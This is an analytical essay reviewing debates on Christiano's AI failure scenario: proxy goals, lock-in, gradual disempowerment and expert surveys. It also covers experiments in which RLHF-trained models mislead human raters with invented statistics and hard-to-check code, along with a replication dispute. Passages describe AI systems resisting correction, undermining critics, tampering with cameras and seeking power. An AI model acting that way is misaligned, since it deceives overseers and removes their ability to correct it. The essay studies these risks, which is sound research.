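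Several readers objected that economists have studied these subjects for years. They cited research on trust, national culture and credible threats, and the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, awarded for work on how political institutions affect prosperity. One reader added that a government can subsidise domestic factories if it wants them. These objections matter for step 2, because a society that can recognise a neglected good and pay for it need not let the measurable goal win out.

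Another reader doubted Ngo's claim that few mainstream economists had considered autonomy when they judged President Trump's tariffs. Ngo checked five pieces. The three more conventional ones didn't discuss how tariffs affect American geopolitical power, but the other two did, and he called the result somewhat ambiguous. Five pieces is a very small sample, and a larger one could show whether experts leave goods like autonomy out of their advice or merely give them less weight than Ngo would.

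By contrast, *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that people who think about the very long-run future make too little use of economics, political science, law and public choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to political decisions, and that bad futures look less likely when these tools are used. But it also argues that liberal institutions will need updating, perhaps radically, to bring AI systems into the economic and political order. This makes its argument less reassuring, because updating institutions requires the kind of deliberate steering that Christiano expects to become harder.

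### From short tasks to long ones

Step 1 would fail if capable AI could pursue vague goals as well as precise ones. Tobias Baumann, another commenter on *What failure looks like*, expected that a generally intelligent system could do this, and saw the bias towards measurable goals as a limitation of current methods. Christiano agreed that AI need not have this bias. But he said machine learning largely means trying many things and doing more of what works, and that getting past this would in some sense require solving alignment.

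Ngo described how AI might learn to pursue hard-to-measure goals without a separate breakthrough. Developers can't easily train a system on ten-year tasks, because they would have to wait ten years for each result. They will instead train it on short tasks and rely on it to apply what it learns to long ones. Similarly, someone given spoken instructions in a new field soon picks up its subtle concepts as well as the things that are easy to count. An AI that had learned to be helpful over an hour might also be helpful over a decade.

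Christiano thought systems might well learn to work over longer periods, but he didn't think this would make their goals any better. One way to reach further ahead is to use a short-range prediction repeatedly. A system that can predict next month's crime reports can predict reports ten years from now by feeding each prediction into the next one 120 times, but it is still predicting reports rather than crimes. Another way is for a system to gather money and influence first and pursue its original goal later, which also leaves the goal unchanged.

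Ngo pointed out that good aims would also carry over from short tasks to longer ones. A system that wanted to help someone for a week would probably want to help for a year. So the outcome depends on whether the system learned, on its short tasks, to do what people ask or to do what they would rate highly, not on the length of the task.

Ngo argued that a system's aims would form around what people want, because it has to work out what people's instructions mean throughout its training. It may also never observe its own score, and early on it isn't much good at fooling anyone. Christiano answered that a system that followed instructions without regard to its score would probably score worse in training, and that models already seemed to respond to quirks in how people label their work. He was not very pessimistic, though. He would tell people who thought a good outcome was unlikely that its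 chance was at least 25 or 50 per cent if developers really tried, and tell optimists that it was at most 50 or 75 per cent.

They also disagreed about whether people could detect that a system had learned the wrong thing. Ngo distinguished feedback that is cheap enough to train on from slower, more expensive checks of systems already in use. Another participant suggested that one of these checks could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much, because people need to make it only once. Ngo imagined whole academic disciplines studying the effects of the most powerful systems. A system that had never trained against those studies would have had no practice at fooling them, and if people could compare results only once a year, their selection would be too slow to teach it how.

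Christiano expected the gap between the two kinds of feedback to be small. He thought developers could realistically collect 10,000 past examples of one-year plans. A system that can handle timescales from a second to a month has already covered a range of about a million to one, so going from a month to two years is only a small step further. Developers will also look for training methods that make systems do well on the expensive checks. More fundamentally, he argued that both kinds of feedback are people's estimates of how things are going, rather than the thing people really want. He imagined training a system on ratings made after a week and checking it with ratings made after a year, when what mattered was the rating people would give after a century. He thought even that would be much better than the real situation, but still saw a significant chance that a system would pass the one-year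 check and go wrong later.

Researchers can test much of this by experiment. They can train models on cheap ratings, hold back a slower and more accurate measure, and see which one the models satisfy when the two conflict. If models usually satisfy the better measure without being trained on it, step 1 is doubtful. For goals that nobody can measure, there is no better measure to hold back, so this kind of experiment can show only how models behave on tasks that seem similar. Researchers could also track how long a task developers can afford to train on. Christiano thought the odds were about even that useful long-run results would be too expensive to train on.

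People might also get better at measuring. In the same discussion about the original essay, John Maxwell suggested trying many measurements and keeping those that generalise best. Jan Kulveit thought human values might be a complicated combination of easily measured goals and a model of the world, in which case a good enough set of proxies could represent them. Kulveit added that the match might not hold as AI grows further. Both ideas would narrow the gap in step 1 if someone can tell which measurements are good.

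### Five hundred gallons of vinegar

In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best solution to problems in which the goal and the constraints are all linear. He later used it to plan his own diet, and promised to eat whatever the computer recommended. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next plan called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and went on a sensible diet.

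*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019), by a writer who uses the name Grue_Slinky, argues that people who get a powerful new method try it on everything and soon notice where it doesn't solve their problem. Its main example is the computer. People mostly used computers for problems they wanted to solve and went on valuing things no machine could calculate, such as love, honour and justice, though somebody in 1950 might have feared that computers would make people forget them.

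One reply was that Dantzig's program only gave advice, which he could read and ignore. A system that acts on the world by itself can do harm before anyone looks at its plans, and its mistakes may be less obvious. The diet was also an easy case because anybody can see that nobody should drink 500 gallons of vinegar, and the program had no influence on what Dantzig thought about food. His story shows that people drop a bad proxy quickly when they can recognise a bad result, but Christiano's argument concerns cases where they can't.

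Grue_Slinky also asked where the evidence was. Companies had already deployed a lot of machine learning by the end of 2019, and Grue_Slinky saw no particular sign of the decline that Christiano described. One commenter replied that AI still had very little economic effect, and that the scenario applied only once AI was responsible for perhaps 90 per cent of the economy. The same commenter still counted concerns about unfair automated decisions as early evidence for the scenario, and others pointed to social media feeds. The 90 per cent threshold is a reasonable defence of step 5, but applied to the whole argument it would let supporters dismiss almost any lack of evidence until very late. Steps 1 and 3 should have visible effects much earlier, so Grue_Slinky's objection becomes stronger the longer those effects fail to appear in systems under heavy optimisation pressure.

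The last objection was that a gap between measurable and hard-to-measure goals is only one of many ways AI's abilities could be uneven. In 2019, deep learning also needed huge labelled datasets and was poor at reasoning about causes, and a writer could have built a gloomy story on either weakness. The commenter who proposed the 90 per cent threshold expected AI to overcome the other weaknesses and thought this gap the most likely to last. Language models have since learned mostly from unlabelled text, which supports the commenter's view about datasets. Ngo and Christiano disagreed about whether the gap will last, and that question is still open.

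### Stronger reasoning, smaller share

AI could also make people better at steering. Ngo noted that Google's search engine, though designed mainly around easily measured results, gives people far better access to information than they had before. He expected similar benefits from translation, scientific tools and personalised teaching. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented under *What failure looks like* that he somewhat expected people to solve this part of the problem by default, because improving human reasoning is a natural use for powerful AI.

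Carl Shulman, who also studies the long-term effects of AI, thought the slow decline that Christiano described would be unstable. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo damage such as feeds that manipulate users for clicks. If they had already lost the power to undo the damage, he expected them to go on to lose almost all control. Another commenter replied that a partly aligned system might aim at the wrong thing when people asked it to improve alignment, so using it this way would work best if people could check its answers. Experiments on AI help for human judges bear on whether people can do that.

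Christiano accepted that people would benefit, but said his claim was about their share of influence. He argued that a tool that improves human reasoning may improve automated reasoning at least as much. Ngo found this answer incomplete. He pointed out that someone writing a few centuries ago could have correctly warned that machines would overtake human muscle, yet the loss of relative strength turned out not to be a disaster.

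Christiano answered that physical power is equally useful for any long-term goal. An excavator can dig the foundations of a hospital or a casino. Automated reasoning might be much more useful for some goals than others, so its growth could change which goals win. Ngo's comparison therefore depends on step 1, and will largely hold if AI turns out to help with unmeasurable goals about as much as with measurable ones. However, an excavator's driver still decides where to dig, whereas people may hand that kind of decision to AI as well.

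The economist Robin Hanson doubted that cleverer machines would leave people worse off. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), he applied economists' principal–agent models to AI. In these models, a worker, called the agent, can earn extra income, known as agency rents, from what the employer can't see. Hanson said the large literature on this problem had not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Its models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in them are still modest. He suspected, for example, that a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers would do better with more capable ones.

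Christiano replied that those models assume a perfectly rational employer too. He also changed the example so that the king next door gets much cleverer advisers, and the child has to keep up by relying more and more on the child's own advisers, until the rivalry is too complicated for the child to follow. Hanson answered that some models do pair a limited employer with a perfectly rational agent, and that they don't show huge extra losses. He asked for a concrete model in which a gap in intelligence causes such losses. Until somebody builds one, the child monarch example illustrates Christiano's claim but isn't evidence for it.

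Yet people could lose influence even if Hanson is right about rents. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* points out that AI systems could gain influence through agency rents of an ordinary size. People might keep getting richer and still end up with less say over the future than AI systems. Economists could observe this as it happened by tracking how much income and property AI systems control and how often people overrule them.

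Some of the remaining disagreement is about values. Hanson has compared a future among far more capable machines to retiring abroad, where it matters most that the locals obey the law and respect a pensioner's property. Christiano cares about people's share of influence as well as their wealth. The commenter who proposed the 90 per cent threshold pictured a world in which everyone alive leads a great life, but the future loses more than 99 per cent of its potential value because people no longer shape it. The commenter described this picture to about six people interested in AI safety, and none of them shared it. Like the commenter, they found Christiano's scenario convincing, but they expected everyday life in it to be worse than it is now.

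## Whether people could still reverse course

Step 5 holds that people who had lost influence to AI could not take it back, even if they wanted to. Researchers call this kind of irreversible situation lock-in, and it would turn a long series of institutional failures into a permanent loss. Christiano's essay gives little detail on how lock-in would come about, so Clarke proposed five mechanisms.

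### Five ways to get stuck

People might fail to reverse course because short-term incentives defeat collective action. Suppose a police chief realises that a predictive algorithm is biased against people of colour. Dropping it would probably raise the department's reported crime rate and damage the chief's career. All the departments might prefer that none of them used the algorithm, but each does better by keeping it. Shah doubted that this example showed a harm, because people might decide on reflection that they prefer a biased algorithm with less crime and lower costs to biased officers with more crime and higher costs. Clarke accepted the point, but added that the comparison should include how far each use of the algorithm entrenches it or sets a precedent.

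Another mechanism is regulatory capture, in which people who profit from a proxy use their money to protect it. Clarke reports that Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators wanted new rules after problems with user data and misinformation in the 2016 election.

Honest disagreement can also delay a repair. People still argue about whether capitalism is good in the long run, because nobody knows whether growth will produce solutions faster than it produces damage. AI would make such arguments lopsided, because anyone who thought things were going well could point to rising figures for health, income and reported satisfaction, while critics might have only a vague sense that life could be better.

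Dependence makes a problem hard to fix, even when everyone agrees on the fix. Clarke imagines research showing that using electricity will eventually make the future worse. Societies would try to modify the grid or refute the research, but they would be very unlikely to switch the power off, because that would nearly cause a collapse. Going back would be harder still if people had also lost the skills to do the work themselves.

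Finally, AI systems may resist attempts to correct them. If changing a system's goal would lower its score on the present one, the system can score higher by preventing the change. How it does so depends on how far ahead it plans. A police system that minimises each day's complaints might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but it gains nothing from a ten-year campaign to convince the public that complaining is useless. A more general system could divide its critics over unrelated issues, cut funding for alternative kinds of AI, or undermine the leaders of the opposition.

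Clarke thinks the last two mechanisms could make the loss permanent, while the others mostly cause delay. Shah also gave the last two the most weight.

The closest historical parallel Clarke found is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. British traders offered guns and metal tools for land, and tribes that refused were in danger, because those without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Trade made the Māori richer at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi knowing it would bring more settlers. But the British bought land very cheaply, acquiring over 30 per cent of the country in 1848 for roughly 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars to keep what they had. Since then, Māori values have been only one of many influences on the country's future.

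The case shows that a group can lose control through a series of trades that each looked sensible. But the British wanted land and power from early on, so the case is weaker evidence about systems that only pursue a score. Clarke also chose precedents in which the mechanisms took effect, and suggested that someone look for cases in which they didn't. Britain's abolition of the slave trade may be one, since it happened despite short-term incentives and a wealthy lobby.

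### Whether lock-in requires AI that seeks power

A commenter on a later review of threat models argued that none of the five mechanisms leads to an existential catastrophe (a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential) unless AI systems also seek power. A system seeks power if it gathers resources and resists correction because this helps it achieve its goals.

The commenter went through the mechanisms in turn. Short-term incentives and honest disagreement already trouble societies, and there is no obvious reason for them to get much worse over hundreds of years. Regulatory capture comes from the bad values of the people who control AI, so it would remain a problem even if AI did exactly what they wanted. Dependence does no lasting harm as long as people can still find and fix faults in the systems they depend on. YouTube, for example, first designed its recommendations to maximise clicks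 and later changed them to learn from human feedback. The last mechanism, opposition from AI systems, is itself a kind of power-seeking.

The reply to this objection depends on step 4. YouTube's staff could change the algorithm because they could see that clicks were a poor guide. If people can't tell which systems are faulty, they may leave a bad one in place for a very long time even though nothing stops them from replacing it. But they might learn to judge better over several centuries, and they could then replace a system that didn't resist. So step 4 can explain a long delay by itself, but permanence seems to need either resistance or some irreversible physical change, as with the climate.

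Another participant in that discussion accepted the objection and thought that power-seeking by misaligned AI was the main way the problem could become permanent. Without such power-seeking, they saw a missed opportunity to use AI for problems that lack quick feedback, such as improving governance, and compared the loss to the failings of an education system.

This makes the two parts of Christiano's essay harder to separate. The harm in Part I could be serious even if no system sought influence, but the claim that nobody can undo it may depend on such a system. The two dangers could also have the same source, since a system trained only to score well might learn to resist correction because correction would lower its score.

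### Faults that people overlook

Resistance would matter less if people found the faults while AI systems were still too weak to resist. Engineers usually find and fix faults by building something, seeing what goes wrong, and trying again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) argues that training on human approval breaks this cycle because it makes the remaining problems harder to see.

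He compares it to a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors but also stop the software from reporting others, so undetected problems build up and customers have a worse experience. RLHF has the same structure, with raters in place of the dashboard.

Suppose a model has 100 kinds of fault and raters reliably notice 80 of them. If training removes those 80, the model is much better, but raters overlook all the faults that remain, so further ratings don't help developers find them. This can happen without any deception, and in weak models as well as strong ones. If an overlooked fault also makes the work look better, training will make that fault more common.

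One objection is that organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time, and humanity has survived. Wentworth answers that wiping out the species was hard with twentieth-century capabilities. That may be true, but organisations also recover from hidden problems, often because auditors, customers or journalists look at something the incentive scheme ignored. AI developers can likewise use checks that played no part in training, and users can complain, as they did before OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. Approval training completely prevents this kind of recovery only if nobody looks at anything except the ratings. Wentworth expects developers to weaken their other checks too, by training a model until a fault they have found no longer shows up, whether or not they have fixed its cause.

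People may also fail to check the right things. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone, which looks to him like a strange ritual. If one AI adviser warns that the powder will explode and another says that the ritual lets the enemy see distant places, the lord doesn't know enough to decide between them, even after hearing them debate. He could test the powder, but only by following a dangerous procedure he doesn't understand, on the advice of a system he has no reason to trust.

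Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and ordinary testing missed its worst effects, which appeared only after decades of widespread use. Lead also made people less intelligent and more aggressive, so judgement worsened in absolute terms among the people who had to notice the problem. Governments eventually banned leaded petrol. People supervising AI might have a harder task, because its faults could become harder to detect each time researchers find a better way to measure them, which didn't happen with lead poisoning.

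### How long people would have

Shulman expected that a half-controlled world would either be repaired with the help of AI or end in an almost total loss of control. In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, the only lasting mix of human and AI control he could imagine was geographical. For example, AI systems might take over the United States and China while people in Japan kept control of their own AI and robot army, and both kinds of state might survive.

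Christiano had already said in the exchange that he expected the period described in Part I to be short. He thought AI capable of causing a catastrophe would probably arrive only just before technology began to advance explosively, and that a robot takeover might follow roughly a year after things went wrong. People looking back from 2050 at a civilisation that had enclosed the sun to capture its energy, he wrote, might not care much about what had happened in 2048 and 2049. He admitted that Part I was misleading in this respect, and said he had concentrated on that period because he thought it was the last in which people could have prevented the outcome.

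He also thought the world might still look fine. Developers could probably stop AI systems from killing people by training them to choose actions that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. People would still rate those videos as acceptable once things had gone badly wrong, and seeing the problem would require understanding facts too complicated for a human.

Shulman pointed out that Christiano himself had described how such a system could tamper with the camera. Christiano replied that most ways of doing this first involve partial tampering that even a weaker AI could detect and penalise. He expected this defence to fail eventually, but quite late.

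His median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe, so he considered the most realistic failures to be near misses, in which people had solved enough of the problem to prevent obvious disasters but not enough to stay in control.

Shulman and Christiano therefore disagreed less about the end state than the original essay suggests. Neither expected people to spend centuries in a comfortable world they could no longer steer. This also weakens the first claim in step 5, that people never widely recognise the failure. If a robot takeover follows within about a year, people will probably recognise it, though perhaps too late.

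A short period also changes which of Clarke's mechanisms matter. Deskilling would add little, because professional schools would not close and a generation would not forget its skills within a year. Resistance from AI systems and confusion about what was happening could still have a large effect. Clarke was unsure whether speed would help overall. More people might have acted on climate change if it had happened faster, but institutions respond slowly even after they recognise an emergency.

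Shulman's remedy would have to work in the same short time. AI might speed up repairs as much as damage, but people would still have to tell good repairs from bad ones, which the lord with two advisers could not do.

### When institutions stop needing people

Shulman also assumed that people with well-behaved AI would use it to keep control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give reasons to doubt this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because those systems have never been able to run without people, a dependence that is easy to miss because it has always been there.

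Farmers, drivers and baristas, for example, supply coffee to earn money, and customers can afford it mostly because they earn money at work too. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. If AI took over most of the work, people would lose their wages, their power to strike and much of their influence over what companies produce.

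Governments depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and, in most cases, obey the law without constant force. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that get most of their revenue from oil, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they need less from them. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police could need even less from its citizens.

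Ideas that destroyed the communities that held them have usually disappeared with those communities, which placed a natural limit on harmful ideas. AI systems could preserve and spread such ideas without human believers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between these systems, which might let one correct another, can also spread the damage. Suppose wages collapse and the government responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the government's payments, while most of its revenue would come from the companies instead of from citizens' taxes. The companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. The policy would protect people's incomes but weaken their influence over the state. Giving voters more power could restore that influence, but it would also make the state more vulnerable to whatever AI had done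 to the culture.

Unlike Christiano's argument, this one doesn't require anyone to fool an evaluator. Every AI system could do exactly what its owner asked, and every owner could judge the result correctly. A company would replace its staff because AI was cheaper, and a ministry would automate its offices because they then worked better. People could therefore become unable to reverse course even if steps 3 and 4 were false. So experiments in which AI misleads its raters don't support this argument, and a perfect method for checking AI's work wouldn't answer it.

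Both arguments assume that, under competition, those who hold back will lose influence to those who don't. They also overlap on oversight, as Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano's essay when they argue that AI labour may become too fast, extensive and complex for people to supervise.

However, the claim that institutions respond only to those they need is too simple. Retired people supply little labour, but governments are very responsive to them because they vote and own property. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the state's dependence on its citizens that helped to create them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway's police, judges and civil servants are still people, as are the workers whose taxes help to pay for pensions. No state has yet existed that needed none of these people, so there is no historical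 case that could settle the question.

### Would people resist?

If people could see this happening, they might stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Both describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. New technology has often provoked organised resistance, such as the machine-breaking by English textile workers in 1811 and 1812 and the attacks on threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage training data, and American screenwriters' demands for rules on AI in 2023. Many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the machine-breakers.

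Jedlička also doubts that the same decline would happen everywhere. The European Union has strong traditions of workers' rights and social security, which might soften the loss of jobs. China's government tightly controls how companies use AI. These differences could lead to several futures, and in some of them the decline might reverse. Even the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives, and this is the "social singularity" of the title.

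*Gradual Disempowerment* already responds to parts of this criticism. It argues that AI surveillance and automated forces could let a state predict and shut down unrest before it became effective. On differences between countries, it warns that if some give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence. It also discusses possible corrections at length, including taxes on AI revenue, limits on AI ownership of assets, and faster democratic processes. But Kulveit and colleagues treat these as things people ought to do, whereas Jedlička expects resistance to arise whether or not anyone plans it.

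The historical examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. The screenwriters had more bargaining power because the studios needed their scripts, but AI could remove that kind of need. Resistance therefore seems most likely to succeed early, while employers and governments still depend on the people resisting.

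Jedlička expects people whose incomes depend on the AI industry to defend it against those who have lost their jobs or autonomy. Such a conflict would make a smooth decline less plausible, but the side trying to preserve human influence might not win.

Shulman's point about using AI to fix AI is harder for Kulveit and colleagues to answer than it was for Christiano, because they accept that individual systems may behave well. A person with a trustworthy AI adviser could learn that a new policy would weaken citizens' control and get help organising against it. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. They reply that individuals and institutions would still have strong incentives to hand over more decisions, and that restrictions cost money, which tempts people to evade them. Good advice could show people the danger without giving any of them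 enough reason to act alone. It is an important open question whether it could also help millions of people act together.

### What researchers expect

Surveys can show how far people who study the subject agree about step 5, but not whether it is true. In August 2020, 75 of 135 researchers in AI safety and governance answered a survey whose results were published in 2021. They assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely it was that each of several scenarios had happened. One scenario was the permanent loss of some human influence described in Part I of Christiano's essay.

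If a catastrophe happens, the median probability was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five named scenarios, and 20 per cent for "other scenarios". A researcher who put the overall chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and gave this scenario a tenth of that, would put its probability at 2 per cent.

Respondents disagreed a lot despite the similar medians. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, while 89 per cent of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10 per cent or less. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The question also excluded cases in which a single hostile AI took over or the influence-seeking systems of Part II caused a collapse. Anyone who thought that only power-seeking AI could make a loss permanent had little reason to give the Part I scenario much weight, so the median suggests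 that many respondents did not hold that view.

Later surveys didn't repeat this question. A much larger one in 2023 asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely they thought human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was. About half put the chance at 5 per cent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, objected that the survey didn't specify how this would happen. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was still important to know whether most AI researchers were concerned.

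*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) noted that data was still lacking on which scenarios experts find most plausible. It found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. They may be less worried because they don't know the arguments, or they may never have studied the arguments because they weren't worried.

The most recent survey of a group similar to the one surveyed in 2020 dates from February 2026 and covered 59 people at a summit for leaders and thinkers concerned with existential risk. Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, and the mean was 34 per cent. The question combined very different outcomes, and some respondents said that permanent disempowerment need not make the future bad. When asked where the field should direct its effort, 43 of the 59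 wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, while the average answer slightly favoured less work on takeover by misaligned AI. Those answers measure where respondents thought extra effort would be most useful, not which danger they thought more likely. The organisers acknowledged that the sample probably leaned towards people who already took these risks seriously, and one critic guessed that those invited represented only about 30 per cent of the thinking in the field.

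## Experiments that train AI against an evaluator

Researchers have tested step 3 by training models against flawed evaluators. Step 3 concerns the case in which a person reads a poor answer and approves it. This is worse than when a model trained with RLHF exploits mistakes only in the reward model that stands in for human raters. If the reward model scores length too highly, for example, the model may write very long answers, but a person who reads one can usually see that it is poor.

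### Past the peak

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimise against a reward model before it stops being useful. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores, which they called "gold", as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models to predict the gold scores, and optimised language models against these smaller models.

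They used two methods. In best-of-*n*, a language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Either method moves the model's behaviour away from where it began. Gao and colleagues measured this distance as *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gold score then followed two simple formulas:

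- best-of-*n*: gain = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: gain = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the reward model's mistakes eat into the benefit. With best-of-*n*, the gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and has disappeared by *d* = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the results would be:

| Answers to choose from (approx.) | *d* | Gain in gold score |
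|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

With these invented values, choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from six, and choosing from 24 million is no better than taking the first. The small reward model's score keeps rising, like the proxy in the town example. Gao and colleagues fitted the real formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still predicted the results well when they tried 60,000.

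The fall after the peak rules out the mildest form of Goodhart's law, in which harder selection never reduces the true score, as in the hiring example. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked no better than stopping training early. The formula also suggests that repeatedly training new reward models on fresh ratings could help. If α and β stay the same, spreading the same total distance over *k* rounds adds β*d* log *k* to the final gain. This resembles the repairs in step 4, and it works here because the gold judge is always right about the new outputs.

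*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fit these methods, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for true quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak depends on the amount of rating data. They used a much larger judge and trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, going from a thousand to a million comparisons raises that gain by only about 40 per cent. Developers need about 2.7 times as many comparisons to make use of each further unit of KL divergence. If this also holds for human ratings,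 the amount of human judgement needed would grow much faster than the benefit from it, which would support step 4.

In all three studies, however, the judge was an AI model whose verdict counted as the truth, so no output could mislead it. The studies show that reward models fail under optimisation, but not that people do. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

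### Three minutes to check an answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on their own tests.

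Wen and colleagues could check the raters' verdicts because people without a time limit had determined the right answers to the reading questions, and each programming problem came with an average of 34 tests. The raters earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

These people took no part in the training, which used automatic scores. For reading, Wen and colleagues tried a general reward model trained on people's choices between chatbot answers, and a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on the same kind of argument. For programming, they scored each program on whether it passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

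| Task and training score | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their work more often. Raters judging the task-specific reading model were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance when there are two possible verdicts. The false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted) rose in all three cases, which is a sign of deceptive inflation.

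The trained reading model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations. Its arguments were also consistent, whereas the original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so raters relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed every test a rater wrote. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

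Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes fooled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed score, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the damage.

### The missing stories

Wen and colleagues described their method as a standard RLHF pipeline and the misleading behaviour as unintended. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that description in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They had planned to build on the experiment, but when they repeated the training for the reading task, their models answered with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

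They traced this to two faults in the code. First, the training program cut each story off after 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the average passage had about 5,000. GPT-4o compared the short and full versions and judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the short ones did not contain enough information to settle the question. Second, the reward model received the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the story. The trained model therefore usually could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, but training could still reward arguments that sounded convincing.

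Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and had it reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52 to about 50 per cent.

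They accept that optimising human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. But they object that the experiment shows little about how strong the incentive is when developers train on paid raters' judgements in the usual way.

The original team replied that the flaws were part of the design. They used a reward model that couldn't see the story to imitate weak human supervision, since people with limited time can't check a long text either. They had not told the AI to deceive anyone, trained it on examples of deception, or explicitly rewarded it for deception. They added that common training software also shortens texts, and that companies with less computing power may have to do the same. They stood by the word "unintended" but accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

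This is a reasonable defence of the weak reward model but not of the shortened stories, because a rater's lack of time doesn't explain why the model doing the task should be unable to read the full text. The published paper mentioned neither choice, so readers had no reason to think the setup was unusual.

The re-examination also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues attributed the effect entirely to the missing text. But when they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the original pattern of a rising score and falling accuracy did not return, so the newer model or the new instructions must also have made a difference. The researchers recruited no human raters. Their corrected model still got 28 per cent of the questions wrong, and nobody measured whether training had made those wrong answers more convincing.

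The measurements on people still hold. Raters who had the whole passage accepted more of the model's wrong answers after it was trained, although nobody had meant to make it deceptive. So training can produce arguments that mislead people when the score rewards persuasion and the correct answer is unavailable. The reading results are not good evidence that well-run RLHF does this, and the one corrected experiment suggests the opposite.

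The programming result is less in doubt. The experiment's code truncated about 35 per cent of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check. But most descriptions were complete, and a score based on two easy tests rewards a model for passing easy tests even when it is given the whole problem. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, so it is unknown how much of the effect would remain after a correction.

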